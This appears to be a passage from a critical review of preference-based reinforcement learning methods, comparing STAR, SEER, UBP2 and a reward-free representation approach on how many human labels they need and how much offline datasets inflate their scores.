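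*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* avoids D4RL, the source of the AntMaze and locomotion datasets, because of what Li, Misra and colleagues in 2023 called the "survival instinct" of offline reinforcement learning. A cautious offline agent stays close to the recorded behaviour, so if that behaviour is good, the agent can do well even when it trains on wrong rewards.

One of STAR's locomotion datasets doesn't seem useful for comparing how well the methods use labels. Half of its recorded runs come from an expert two-legged walker, and every method in the table above scored between 107 and 111 on it, including the plain reward model and the agent with the true reward.

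Other D4RL datasets are more demanding. On recordings from a half-trained hopper, the plain reward model scored 11.6 and STAR scored 85.3. In AntMaze, an offline version of TD3 that also imitates the data scored almost zero even with the true reward, so staying close to the data is not enough there.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* also tests its method on Adroit, a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen, using two datasets with 100 human labels each. In one dataset 60% of the labels contradicted the true reward, and in the other 55% did, so a reward model that fitted them perfectly would rank clips in the wrong order more often than not. Yet the paper's method scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two datasets, and a rival method, DPPO, scored 76.3 and 75.1.

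The paper concludes that noisy labels limit its method's performance on this task. They may, but much of the score probably comes from the recorded demonstrations rather than the labels. The annotators may also have noticed something useful that the true reward leaves out. On four-legged tasks, where the recordings came from undirected exploration, all the preference-based methods tested performed worse as the share of corrupted labels approached half. Such recordings are a better test of whether a method learns from its labels.

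STAR's offline scores therefore show only that its learned reward was good enough not to spoil the result, not that 100 human labels are nearly as informative as the true reward. Running the same algorithm with zero rewards or shuffled labels would show how much the scores depend on the labels, but Bai and colleagues report no such control.

The online results are less susceptible to this problem. An agent that gathers its own experience has no expert recordings to learn from, so it needs a useful reward to find good behaviour.

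### New behaviours from 50 answers

Bai and colleagues taught four behaviours with 50 human comparisons each: a walker marching with a lowered body, a cheetah prowling, a cheetah jumping high and a hopper doing a backflip. Fifty comparisons take a person about three to four minutes. For SEER, they had earlier used 200 comparisons to teach a cheetah to run on its hind legs.

The evidence is video of the trained robots, which shows that 50 answers can be enough to teach a recognisable skill. It doesn't show that smoothing or conservative values made the difference, because no other method was trained on the same answers, and PEBBLE might have learned the skill too. Cheng and colleagues' backflip experiment with RIME was more informative on this point, because they also trained PEBBLE on human comparisons and it did worse.

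### Label counts in newer work

Two methods from 2026 also aim to save labels. The method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* learns as much as possible from unlabelled data before it uses any comparisons. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) have the agent seek out experience that its models are uncertain about. Neither paper includes STAR in its experiments, so neither independently checks STAR's results.

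| Method | Source of experience | Labels per task | Who answers | Steps per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, online | agent's own practice | 100 to 4,000 | scripted teacher | 50 |
| STAR, offline | fixed datasets | 100 to 1,000 | people | 100 |
| Reward-free representations | fixed datasets | 2,000 | scripted teacher | 25 or 200 |
| Reward-free representations | fixed datasets | 100 or 200 | people | 25 or 100 |
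| UBP2 | agent's own practice | 500 to 10,000 | scripted teacher | 10 |

These label counts are not a fair way to rank the methods, because a label on a 200-step clip covers far more behaviour than one on a 10-step clip, and the tasks differ in difficulty. The methods also differ in where the agent's experience comes from. On the cheetah running task, the reward-free method scored 249.5 with 2,000 labels and STAR scored 713.5 with 100, but STAR's agent could practise running, while the other agent had only recordings of undirected exploration.

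*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* starts by training on five million unlabelled transitions for each type of robot. This produces a whole family of policies, indexed by a vector z of typically a few hundred numbers. Each z stands for a possible reward function and selects a policy that should do well under it. The labels then only have to identify the right z. If b⁺ and b⁻ are the learned summaries of the preferred and rejected clips, the basic model is

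$$P[\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-] = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(z^\top b^+ - z^\top b^-\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a few hundred adjustable numbers in place of a whole reward network. When the summaries are fixed, the loss is convex, so the search for z can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. A second stage then fine-tunes the networks along with z.

The loss used for fine-tuning replaces the two products with cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. In the version in the paper's main text, the gap therefore cannot exceed 2, nor the predicted probability 88%. This limits overconfidence much as label smoothing does. With an ordinary learned reward model in the same framework, the average score fell from 846.9 to 714.1 on the four-legged tasks and from 621.7 to 536.6 on the cheetah tasks.

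The paper also tested its method with fewer labels. Cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the average score on the four-legged tasks by only about 10%, which implies a drop from 826.3 to around 744. OPRL, the best earlier preference-based method on these tasks, scored 631.1 with 2,000 comparisons of longer clips. These results are better evidence of a saving in labels than either SEER or STAR provides. On the two-legged walker's tasks, performance also fell gradually with fewer labels. Below 500 comparisons, the method did slightly worse there than PSM, a reward-free method that had access to the true reward.

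Saving labels this way takes extra computation. Pre-training took about 20 hours for each type of robot and fine-tuning took about 10 more, although one round of pre-training can be used for every task with that robot. The recordings also have to cover the behaviour the person wants. In a maze where few recorded runs reached the bottom-right room, the method scored 6.2 on reaching it, compared with 926.6 for the top-left room, where every run began.

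UBP2 directly addresses the shortage of good experience. At each step, the agent uses a learned model of the environment to simulate many sequences of actions. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the long-term value, and takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence. Once the label budget runs out, the agent switches to an ordinary learned policy.

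Nabail and colleagues report average success rates of 76.1% for UBP2 and 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net across ten Meta-World tasks. Their planner scored 62.6% without the uncertainty bonuses and the matching rule for choosing comparisons, so planning alone gave almost no advantage. These rates aren't comparable with STAR's success rates because they are averages over the whole of training, so methods that learn faster score higher. On the sweeping task, for example, UBP2 averaged 36.4% with 5,000 labels.

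With the same label budget as the other methods on each task, UBP2 usually succeeded after fewer simulator steps, so the main result is about samples, as it was for SEER's building task. Nabail and colleagues tried smaller label budgets on only two tasks, and UBP2 remained effective on both.

UBP2 encourages the agent to try uncertain actions, while SEER and STAR keep it close to familiar ones. Nabail and colleagues tested a cautious version of their planner by turning the bonus for uncertainty into a penalty after training. The success rate fell from 77.7% to 30.8% at opening a drawer and from 86.2% to 51.0% at pressing a coffee machine's button. This suggests that a penalty on uncertainty can steer an agent away from good actions as well as overrated ones. It doesn't contradict the STAR results, because STAR applies its caution during training and bases it on the values of recorded actions.
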